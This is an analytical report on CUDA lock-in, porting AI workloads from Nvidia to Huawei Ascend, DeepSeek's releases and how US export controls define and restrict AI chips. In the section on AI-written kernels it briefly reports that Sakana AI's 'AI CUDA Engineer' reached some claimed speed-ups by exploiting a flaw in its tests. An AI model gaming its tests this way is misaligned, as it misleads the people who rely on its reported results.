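A translation layer can run a CUDA program without its source code. ZLUDA, an open-source project by Andrzej Janik, replaces Nvidia's driver library. It receives the PTX that a program would normally pass to Nvidia's driver and compiles it for an AMD GPU. In early 2024 the technology site Phoronix tested ZLUDA with Blender, a 3D graphics program. The CUDA version of Blender, running through ZLUDA, was somewhat faster than the version written for AMD.

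AI programs are harder to translate than graphics programs. They call libraries such as cuDNN, so the translation layer needs a working substitute for each one. They also use Tensor Core instructions that have no exact equivalent on AMD's chips. And if a package contains only finished binaries, the layer has no PTX to translate. SCALE, a compiler from Spectral Compute, avoids some of these problems by turning CUDA source code directly into programs for AMD GPUs.

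Since 2021, the online version of Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit has prohibited users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. Nvidia later added this restriction to the copy of the licence that comes with the software, and the restriction attracted wide attention in March 2024.

The clause covers only the output of Nvidia's tools, which would include PTX and binaries, so it doesn't obviously apply to HIPIFY or SCALE, which start from the developer's own source code. It also binds only people who have accepted the licence, and someone who receives a finished program may never have done so. EU law allows lawful users to decompile software in some cases where they need to make other programs work with it, whatever their contract says, but it is unclear whether running a CUDA program on an AMD chip would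 qualify. The clause probably deters large companies most, since they have lawyers and a relationship with Nvidia to protect.

### Portable kernel languages

Triton, which OpenAI developed, and TileLang, an open-source language that appeared in January 2025, let programmers describe a kernel as operations on whole tiles. For example, a matrix multiplication loads one tile from each matrix, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total and repeats this for the next pair. The compiler divides each tile among threads or cores and chooses the instructions. According to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), TileLang supports Nvidia's CUDA, AMD's ROCm and Apple's Metal as well as Ascend.

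The description of the kernel can carry over to a new chip, but somebody has to write the part of the compiler that produces code for that chip. The best tile sizes and the best order for loading data usually change too. Tools can find some of these settings by timing many combinations, but only from the options that the programmer and compiler provide.

Portable code can also be slow, as PyTorch's attention tests on Nvidia chips showed. In their work on V4 Pro, AMD's engineers often used portable languages as an intermediate step. They moved an important attention routine from generic PyTorch to TileLang, and later to Triton. In AMD's own inference program, they moved the 4-bit calculations from Triton to a kernel in AMD's specialised library. Portable kernels made the model fast enough to use, but the fastest version of each routine wasn't always the most portable one.

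DeepSeek relied heavily on TileLang for V4. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it combined what would have been hundreds of small PyTorch operations into larger kernels. DeepSeek also connected TileLang's compiler to Z3, a program that can prove arithmetic statements, to analyse the complicated calculations of where each number sits in memory. To avoid unintended differences in the last bits of a result, DeepSeek made the compiler simplify formulas in the same way as Nvidia's NVCC, so Nvidia's compiler was the standard of correctness even for code in a portable language.

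### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems could in principle remove most of the remaining labour, since they can write a kernel, test it and try again many times. Early claims about them call for some caution. McMahon mentions the Japanese company Sakana AI, which claimed in early 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" achieved speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Sakana soon admitted that the system had achieved some of its results by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

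Kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips are harder for an AI model to write than kernels for Nvidia's chips because there is much less public code to learn from. A January 2026 paper, *AscendKernelGen*, reported that a general-purpose model failed on all of the more complex Ascend kernels in its tests. The researchers then trained a model on Ascend code with worked explanations and on feedback from running its attempts. Given ten attempts at each kernel, the trained model produced code that compiled for 95.5% of the kernels and gave correct results for 64.3%.

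*AscendCraft*, another paper from January 2026, describes a system that instead writes each kernel in a simple language designed for the purpose, then translates it step by step into Huawei's Ascend C. On a set of test operations, 98.1% of the kernels compiled and 90.4% were correct. Only 46.2% were at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch running one operation at a time, a lower standard than the hand-tuned kernels that large developers use.

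Companies are also using such systems on their own hardware. In late December 2025, Meta described KernelEvolve, which writes kernels for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own chips. Meta said KernelEvolve produced correct versions of 160 PyTorch operations on all three types of chip and cut development time from weeks to hours.

These results suggest that AI systems can already write many of the kernels that a young software stack lacks, where any working kernel is better than none. They don't show that AI can yet match the best engineers on the few kernels that take up most of the computing time. The tests also cover only single operations, whereas a large model needs kernels that work together across many chips. AI models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so a current system would probably succeed more often.

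### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek has used several of these methods to move from Nvidia to Huawei and has published much of the resulting code, but it struggled at first. According to a Financial Times report based on three unnamed sources, summarised in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train the next model, R2, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The "technical problems" could have been faulty hardware, slow connections or bad software, so it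 is unclear how much of the difficulty lay in CANN.

By April 2026 this had changed, at least for inference. Shan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's V4 worked properly on release day with only two software stacks, Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN. A year earlier, DeepSeek's models had worked on the first day only with CUDA. Part of DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips from the start. DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind, which made it easier to run on them than a model designed only for Nvidia.

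Huawei also said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. It is unclear from the company's claim whether the chips did most of the pre-training or only a short stage at the end.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released a set of programming tools for Ascend, which it had developed with Huawei's support:

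- DeepGEMM-Ascend performs matrix multiplications in 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats.
- DeepEP-Ascend moves data between chips for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts.
- TileLang gained native support for the Ascend 950, with automatic scheduling and synchronisation. Earlier support for Ascend had come through separate adapters.

DeepSeek also updated several existing libraries. DeepGEMM-Ascend has the same programming interface as the Nvidia version, so a developer can keep the code that calls it and replace only the library itself. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* argues that the main purpose is to make switching cheaper, rather than to beat Nvidia on speed.

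DeepGEMM-Ascend runs only on the Ascend 950 series and needs a recent version of CANN, which TechRadar gives as 9.20 (probably 9.2.0). DeepEP-Ascend also needs UBMEM, a particular kind of memory connection between chips. DeepSeek ran its published benchmarks on a proof-of-concept hardware kit that it said was not publicly available. An owner of older Ascend 910 chips therefore gains little from either library. Huawei's own software also differs between generations of its chips. Its *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* list a new package of operations for the Ascend 950PR, one of the two main versions of the 950.

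Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see the release as part of an exchange. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove the worth of its chips and software, and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power for its models. They describe Huawei's software as already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. They also found that Huawei sells, or is testing, many variants of the 950 that differ in core count, memory and cache. That could add to the tuning work, because the best settings for one variant may not suit another.

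The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek is also helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips. If so, DeepSeek's later models may need less adaptation because the chips will suit them from the start.

In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its models for customers. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that this first version supported Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not Hopper or older Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had measured its speed only on Nvidia hardware. Two features that make a repeated calculation give identical results also worked only on Nvidia chips, which matters to anyone who wants to check a computation by rerunning it.

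### Published speeds on Ascend and Blackwell

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the production code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, an updated model, on Ascend chips. It also published two hours of measurements from its own service. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that DeepSeek compared Huawei's 950DT, the version with faster memory, with an unnamed rival. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) identifies the rival as an Nvidia Blackwell system and is the source for most of the comparison below. The figures for reading prompts come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

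| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell | Ascend compared with Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Prompt tokens read per second, per card | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Output tokens generated per second, per card | not given here | not given here | 42% |
| Revenue per card-hour at off-peak prices | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |

Each user on the Ascend system received about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That is a good speed for a commercial service, but the figure comes from DeepSeek and nobody has verified it independently.

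Caching shortened the wait for the first token. An average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but 97% of the input was already cached from earlier requests, which left only about 3,000 new tokens to process. The Ascend card reads new text at a third of Blackwell's rate, so the difference in wait between the two would probably be larger for a service with fewer repeated prompts.

TecnoAndroid reports that output on the Ascend card rose 2.75-fold, from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second. Much of the gain came from spreading the model's experts across 64 cards instead of 32, and from better kernels and communication code. Each card then holds fewer experts and spends less time reading weights from memory. At the same speed per user, the article puts the Ascend card's output at about 30% of that of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system, rather than the 42% in DeepSeek's comparison. Such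 ratios depend heavily on the operating conditions.

The remaining gap is probably due more to hardware than to software. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the Ascend card has half as much as a GB200. An output of 42% is not far below that ratio. The card's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is well under a quarter of the GB200's, so a score based on peak arithmetic would understate its value for inference.

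Other companies may not get the same results. UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that the new code needs CANN 9.3 and host computers with Arm processors. The code doesn't include DeepSeek's full caching system or its tools for balancing work across machines. The published performance is much harder to reproduce without the full caching system, because 97% of input comes from the cache. DeepSeek's gains also depend on a mixture-of-experts model and on groups of 128 closely connected chips.

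An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* says the code is still useful to smaller teams because they no longer have to start from nothing. Global Times is Chinese state media, however, and has reason to present the release favourably. Freedom Bunker reports a similar view from Deutsche Bank, which expects the code to reduce duplicated engineering and speed up the move to Chinese chips for inference. DeepSeek has not disclosed what it pays for chips, energy or maintenance, so its revenue figures don't show whether Ascend is cheaper to run.

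### Training on Ascend

Training requires more of the software than inference does. After each forward calculation, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust every weight, which requires a second set of kernels. They must also store more intermediate results and keep exchanging their adjustments. One failed chip can stop thousands of others in a training run, whereas a failed inference request affects one user. Small numerical errors can also build up over weeks of training and ruin the model.

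There is reasonable evidence that Ascend chips can handle post-training. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a team including Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, rather than the small fraction changed by methods that need less computation. The report relies on a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which wants to promote the local chip industry. The announcement is not the only evidence, because *SLAI T-Rex* is a technical paper on full-parameter post-training of the DeepSeek-V4 family on an Ascend system. However, post-training usually takes much less computation than pre-training, and this team started from a model that already worked.

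For pre-training, the most detailed evidence comes from Huawei's own Pangu models. In April 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips, with utilisation of more than 50%. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training run took 6 × 135 × 10⁹ × 13.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

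Utilisation was lower for a mixture-of-experts model, which is closer to DeepSeek's designs. In May 2025 Huawei reported 30% utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Such models send tokens between experts on different chips, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more often.

These percentages compare well with the average of about 20% that Pedersen and colleagues found on a group of Nvidia's clusters. But Huawei's figures come from carefully tuned runs of its flagship models, while the Nvidia average covers many ordinary jobs. An Ascend chip at 50% of its peak can also do less work than an H100 at 40%, because the Ascend's peak is much lower.

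The Pangu reports show that Huawei could pre-train large models on Ascend around the time DeepSeek reportedly failed with R2. If both accounts are right, the hardware was capable of large training runs, but Huawei's own engineers could get much more out of it than an experienced customer could. Huawei also had an easier task, because it was building models to suit its chips, while DeepSeek was porting an approach it had developed on Nvidia's.

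Huawei now says developers have pre-trained more than 40 models directly on Ascend and CANN, according to Dünya's *DeepSeek ve Huawei Nvidia’ya karşı birleşti*. It is hard to conclude much from that number without knowing the sizes of the models and how much computation each one took. DeepSeek still uses Nvidia clusters for training, according to TecnoAndroid, and Deutsche Bank believes Chinese developers still need advanced foreign chips for large-scale pre-training. Better evidence would be a full pre-training run of a leading model on Ascend by a company other than Huawei, with public figures for utilisation, number of interruptions and total time.

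## Whether dependence on Nvidia's software strengthens export controls

DeepSeek now runs its models partly on Huawei's chips but still trains them on Nvidia's. American officials and analysts disagree about whether this dependence helps the US. Some would sell China enough Nvidia hardware to keep its developers on CUDA. Others expect those developers to leave CUDA anyway, and argue that chips sold in the meantime would only give China more computing power.

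### The case for selling chips

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, agreed to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", but he didn't explain how or mention CUDA.

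Nvidia has been more explicit. According to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the collapse of its Chinese market share a "horrible outcome" for the US because it ended a dependence on CUDA that had taken two decades to build. Neither man set out the argument in full, but it seems to need three premises:

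1. Developers who own Nvidia chips write code for CUDA, and that code makes them likely to buy Nvidia again.
2. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips will put their work and money into a Chinese stack.
3. As long as Chinese developers need CUDA, the US has a hold over them.

There is good evidence that existing code keeps developers with Nvidia, at least for training. It is much less clear that this gives the US government leverage over them, because developers can need CUDA even if the US has no practical way to cut off their access. Nvidia also has a large financial interest in the argument. Its disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

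### The case that dependence won't last

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, put the opposite view in CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025). The full version, on the website Just Security, accepts that CUDA ties developers to Nvidia but argues that the tie is temporary:

1. A chip is like a generator, whose manufacturer can't control what the owner powers with it. A utility company, by contrast, keeps control of the supply.
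2. Leaving CUDA is expensive but possible. Anthropic has moved most of its computing from Nvidia GPUs to other chips, and Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's TPUs.
3. Chinese companies have stronger reasons to leave. Their government funds domestic chips, discourages some American ones through energy-efficiency rules and warns that they are a security risk. US export controls have also made American suppliers look unreliable.

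The American examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Google and Amazon can have advanced chips made in Taiwan. A laboratory that leaves Nvidia for their hardware still gets fast chips in large numbers, whereas a Chinese laboratory would get slower chips that are hard to buy. The comparison with a generator also leaves out the driver and firmware, which Nvidia continues to supply after the sale. Chinese developers can run their own software on top of these, but replacing them would be much harder.

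The point about government support is more convincing. Lock-in deters companies from switching vendors by making the switch unprofitable, but a government that wants them to switch for its own reasons can cover the loss.

### Whether controls created the rival stack

Export controls may have weakened China's dependence on CUDA. Bruegel argues that the controls, along with Chinese subsidies, cheap energy and preferences in government purchasing, helped create a captive market for Huawei. Customers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to put up with CANN's faults, and their money and bug reports help Huawei fix those faults. The Next Web reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

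If controls were the main cause, most Chinese efforts should have started after October 2022. The dates give a mixed answer:

| Date | Chinese efforts | US measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The national AI strategy sets goals for 2025 | – |
| 2020 | Huawei already has the Ascend 910A in production; a former Nvidia executive founds the GPU company Moore Threads | The US stops Huawei from using TSMC, which ends production of the 910A |
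| October 2022 | – | First broad restrictions on advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | – | Tighter limits end sales of the H800 |
| 2025 | Officials encourage DeepSeek to use Ascend; Huawei announces that it will open CANN's source code | Policy on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip changes repeatedly |
| 2026 | DeepSeek runs part of its V4 service on Huawei chips from release day | BIS opens a route for H200 sales, then restricts remote access to advanced chips |

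Huawei had a working AI chip, and presumably the basic software to run it, at least two years before the 2022 controls. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips then, so easy access to CUDA did not stop Huawei from building an alternative. Moore Threads has since developed a CUDA rival called MUSA.

Most of the evidence that leading developers used these alternatives comes from later years. For a year after the first controls, Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as the originals but slower connections to other chips. CSIS cites a report that these chips were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. Chinese laboratories had little reason to struggle with CANN while they could buy these chips legally.

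The October 2022 controls probably didn't start the Chinese software stack, but they gave developers more reason to use it. How much they sped it up is hard to tell, since demand for AI chips was growing everywhere and Beijing was promoting domestic suppliers at the same time. American pressure also began before those controls, as the US had already cut Huawei off from TSMC.

Even with a captive market, Chinese chipmakers may not develop a software platform that rivals CUDA. According to a Morgan Stanley projection cited by The Next Web, Huawei would have 62% of China's AI chip market in 2026, Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, would have 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba would have about 5% each. Each company's chips need their own software, so Chinese developers may have to support several software stacks, and the smaller companies' stacks may never attract enough users to mature.

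### The shortage of chips

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that China's main problem is making enough chips. US and allied controls on manufacturing equipment keep Chinese factories several generations behind TSMC. Under assumptions McGuire considers very generous to Huawei, the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Their combined processing power would still be about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

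These percentages use each chip's advertised peak performance, so they don't count any performance lost to Huawei's software. Improving CANN could help Huawei's chips get closer to that peak, but it could not raise the percentages. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that software is not the main limit on China's total computing power.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has since confirmed the shortage, saying in September 2026 that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The details of McGuire's forecasts are less certain. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips. McGuire expected the next-generation Ascend 960 in late 2027, but Huawei now plans to release one version in the first quarter of that year. Peak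 performance figures also overstate what Huawei's chips achieve in practice. McGuire notes that the Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H100's processing score but, by DeepSeek's account, only 60% of its real performance.

Because China is short of AI chips, selling it enough of them to preserve lock-in would add substantially to its computing power. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales could be much lower, since the January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the US. But sales small enough to add little computing power would probably keep few developers on CUDA.

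### What the US could take away

Dependence gives the US leverage only if it can withdraw something that China needs. Chips, software updates, technical support and rented computing differ a great deal in this respect:

| What the US withdraws | Effect on existing work | How the customer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | None at first; growth slows and failed chips become harder to replace | Use old chips for longer, smuggle or buy domestic ones |
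| Software updates | Little at first; newer programs gradually stop working, and faults stay unrepaired | Keep old versions or get copies through other countries |
| Technical support | Depends on the customer's own skills; new or very large clusters suffer most | Hire experienced engineers |
| Rented computing | The work stops as soon as access ends | Move to another provider or to domestic chips |

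Withholding software updates would put pressure on customers slowly, because an Nvidia chip can keep running existing programs with the driver it already has. It would also be hard to enforce, because a company that gets one copy of a new driver can install it on thousands of machines, whereas chip smugglers have to move every unit physically.

Cutting off the supply of new Nvidia chips works better, and dependence on Nvidia's software adds to the effect because a company that loses its supply must replace its CUDA code as well as its hardware. DeepSeek's reported failure to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that this switch can cause a real delay.

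The US can't easily use this leverage more than once, though. Customers who expect a steady supply have little reason to leave CUDA, but a credible threat to cut them off gives them one. Just Security argues that Chinese companies have already learned this from earlier controls. If so, selling them the H200 while keeping the option to stop later would give them a better chip and a good reason to keep working on CANN.

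In the generator comparison, rented computing is most like the utility company, because the provider keeps the chips. Just Security recommended that the US rent out cloud computing and export AI models instead of selling hardware. But in November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) put new limits on that kind of access too, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

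The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, which VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. An H100 has a total processing performance of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit would allow about 760 H100s.

The US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips could let the government cut off access quickly, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre challenging the rule could argue that BIS had recognised the need for a new law.

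The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports them. Chinese retailers and social media companies can therefore keep renting American chips for this work, and their engineers can keep using CUDA. BIS, however, justifies the exemption by saying that such systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

### How export rules treat software

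The US could also try to control the software directly. Its Commerce Control List covers software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations. Items that fall under the export rules but aren't on the list are labelled EAR99, and usually need no licence unless they are going to a restricted country or company, or are meant for a restricted use.

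Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 on the list, and the computers that contain them have 4A090. Each has a matching software entry. Base's *ECCN 3D001*, from an unofficial copy of the list, covers software specially designed for the "development" or "production" of the chips, and Base's *ECCN 4D090* has similar wording for the computers. A program for designing an advanced chip could fit these descriptions, but a library or kernel for running a model on the finished chip would not, because neither entry mentions use.

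This doesn't settle the status of CUDA as a whole, because other parts of the list, such as the entries for encryption, could cover some of its components. The remote-access rule also goes further than the list by restricting items based on their destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips, servers and "associated software and technology" bound for a restricted data centre. If "associated software" includes drivers and libraries, BIS could require a licence to send updates to that data centre. If it means only software for developing and producing chips, the rule adds little control over CUDA.

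BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified software from export controls, with some exceptions, once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Software that anyone can buy may also qualify. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia's licence restricts what users may do with it, so it doesn't necessarily count as published.

American developers can usually publish open-source kernels and compilers, such as an attention kernel or an improvement to Triton, without an export licence, and Huawei can download them like anyone else. Huawei's CANN software supports both Triton and PyTorch, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Bruegel lists Huawei among the companies that help govern PyTorch.

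Huawei gains more from portable code than from code written for Nvidia chips. A kernel like FlashAttention-4 runs only on certain Nvidia chips, so Huawei can learn from its methods but can't use most of the code. A portable compiler already contains much of what Huawei needs, and Huawei's engineers only have to add the part for Ascend. Lock-in therefore limits how much published American software helps Nvidia's rivals, but that software will become more useful to them as developers move from hand-written Nvidia code to portable languages.

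Congress or BIS could narrow the exemption for published software, but that would not remove the copies already in China. It would also make it harder for American projects to accept help from foreign developers. The exemption doesn't cover unpublished software, so an American engineer who writes a private version of a library for one Chinese customer could need a licence.

US policy is moving away from controls on files. The November rule formally removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. US export controls now rely even more on restricting chips and access to them.

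### Huawei's chips outside China

A Chinese stack that foreign customers could buy or rent would weaken those controls in other countries too. US rules can apply to foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, and the November rule kept this principle's worldwide scope for advanced chips. BIS has also tried to discourage the use of Chinese chips. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes guidance that applied General Prohibition 10 to China's advanced chips. That provision bans knowingly dealing in items involved in an export violation. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so the US has grounds to object to at least some Ascend chips.

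Enforcing such a claim would be difficult. When a company in Brazil wants Nvidia chips, BIS can refuse a licence and Nvidia has to comply. If the company uses Ascend chips and CANN, no American supplier is involved. BIS would have to threaten the customer, which would work only if the customer needs something from the US.

Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers abroad on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* attributes the demand to geopolitics and to customers wanting more than one supplier.

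Huawei can sell computing abroad without sending chips there, so the launch may not conflict with Xu's statement in September that Huawei had no plans for a full international expansion. ServerNews describes a new Ascend 950DT cluster in the Chinese port of Shantou, next to a landing station for undersea cables. Customers abroad send their data to the cluster, which returns the model's output. TechNode doesn't give the location of the hardware behind Huawei's own overseas service, so it's unclear whether that service works the same way.

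Foreign sales are probably still small. The Shantou project cost about $150 million, and Chinese developers can't use chips that are serving foreign customers. Sending data to China will also put off some customers. But demand could grow in countries where the US has made Nvidia chips harder to buy. The November rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, except sales to companies with an American parent. Patrick (2026) reported in June that Huawei was already considering Latin America (*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

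A cloud service run from China would also give Beijing the kind of leverage that Just Security advocated for the US. Huawei would keep the chips and update the software, and it could cut off a foreign customer at any time. American officials would control no driver, licence or data centre that they could use to find out what that customer was training.

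## How rules define a controlled chip, and how the definitions have held

American export controls need a definition of an AI chip that designers, exporters and data centres can all apply. BIS has mostly relied on a score that anyone can calculate from a chip's datasheet. The score depends only on the hardware, so two chips with the same score can do very different amounts of useful work. BIS has had to revise its limits several times since 2022, as Nvidia designed new chips to fit them and Chinese companies began renting computing power abroad.

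### Total processing performance

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and a matrix multiplication consists of many of them. Datasheets count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. The score is therefore the datasheet rate multiplied by the bit length, which for the H100 is 989 × 16 = 15,824. BIS's main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

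Many chips have more than one advertised rate, so the rule specifies which to use:

- If a chip supports several number formats, the format with the highest score counts. On the H100, 16-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores gives a score eight times as high as 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores.
- If a chip multiplies numbers of different lengths, such as a 4-bit weight and an 8-bit input, the longer number sets the bit length.
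- Nvidia also advertises higher rates for sparse matrices, in which many of the numbers are zero. BIS uses the rate for dense matrices.
- A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

BIS uses the theoretical peak, which it assumes is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in material such as a brochure. Nobody has to run a program to find the score, and the same formula works for GPUs, TPUs and any other AI chip.

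A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. For these less powerful chips, an exporter has to consider the maker's intentions as well as the datasheet.

### Performance density

A customer could get around a limit on each chip's TPP by buying more chips with lower scores. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS introduced a second measure, performance density, to prevent this. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Only dies made with advanced, three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.

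Dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones leaves its density unchanged. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. A chip with an eighth of the arithmetic capacity and an eighth of the area would have a TPP of 1,978, well below the main threshold, but the same density.

BIS uses the two measures together. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main category, 3A090.a, covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Another category, 3A090.b, covers less powerful data-centre chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

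| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 3A090.a |

The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100, is only slightly above both limits for 3A090.a. BIS therefore seems to have based the limits on an existing product rather than on an estimate of how much computing power is dangerous. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS introduced these limits. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2, so it falls outside both categories.

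### How a fast 4-bit format changes the score

Multiplying speed by bit length gives a chip the same score in each number format, as long as its speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, so both formats give it almost the same score. If a vendor more than doubles the speed when halving the bit length, the score rises.

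Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a good example. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates the TPP of the B200 at 36,000 and that of the later B300 at 54,000. The article doesn't break the scores down by format, but Nvidia's specifications suggest that the increase comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic:

| Format | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 |
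| 8-bit | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 | 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 |

The B300's TPP is 50% higher, but a company that trains models in 16-bit formats gets no extra arithmetic speed from the chip, while one that runs finished models in 4-bit formats gets the full benefit. BIS assigns the chip the same TPP regardless of which format its owner uses.

Better software can also let developers use shorter formats for more of their work. Suppose a developer who has been training in 16-bit formats on B300s learns to train reliably in 4-bit ones. Each chip's peak rate for training rises sixfold, from 2,250 to 13,500 trillion operations per second, but its score doesn't change. The real gain would be smaller, because parts of the calculation usually stay in longer formats and memory doesn't get faster.

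### The connection limit of 2022 and its replacement

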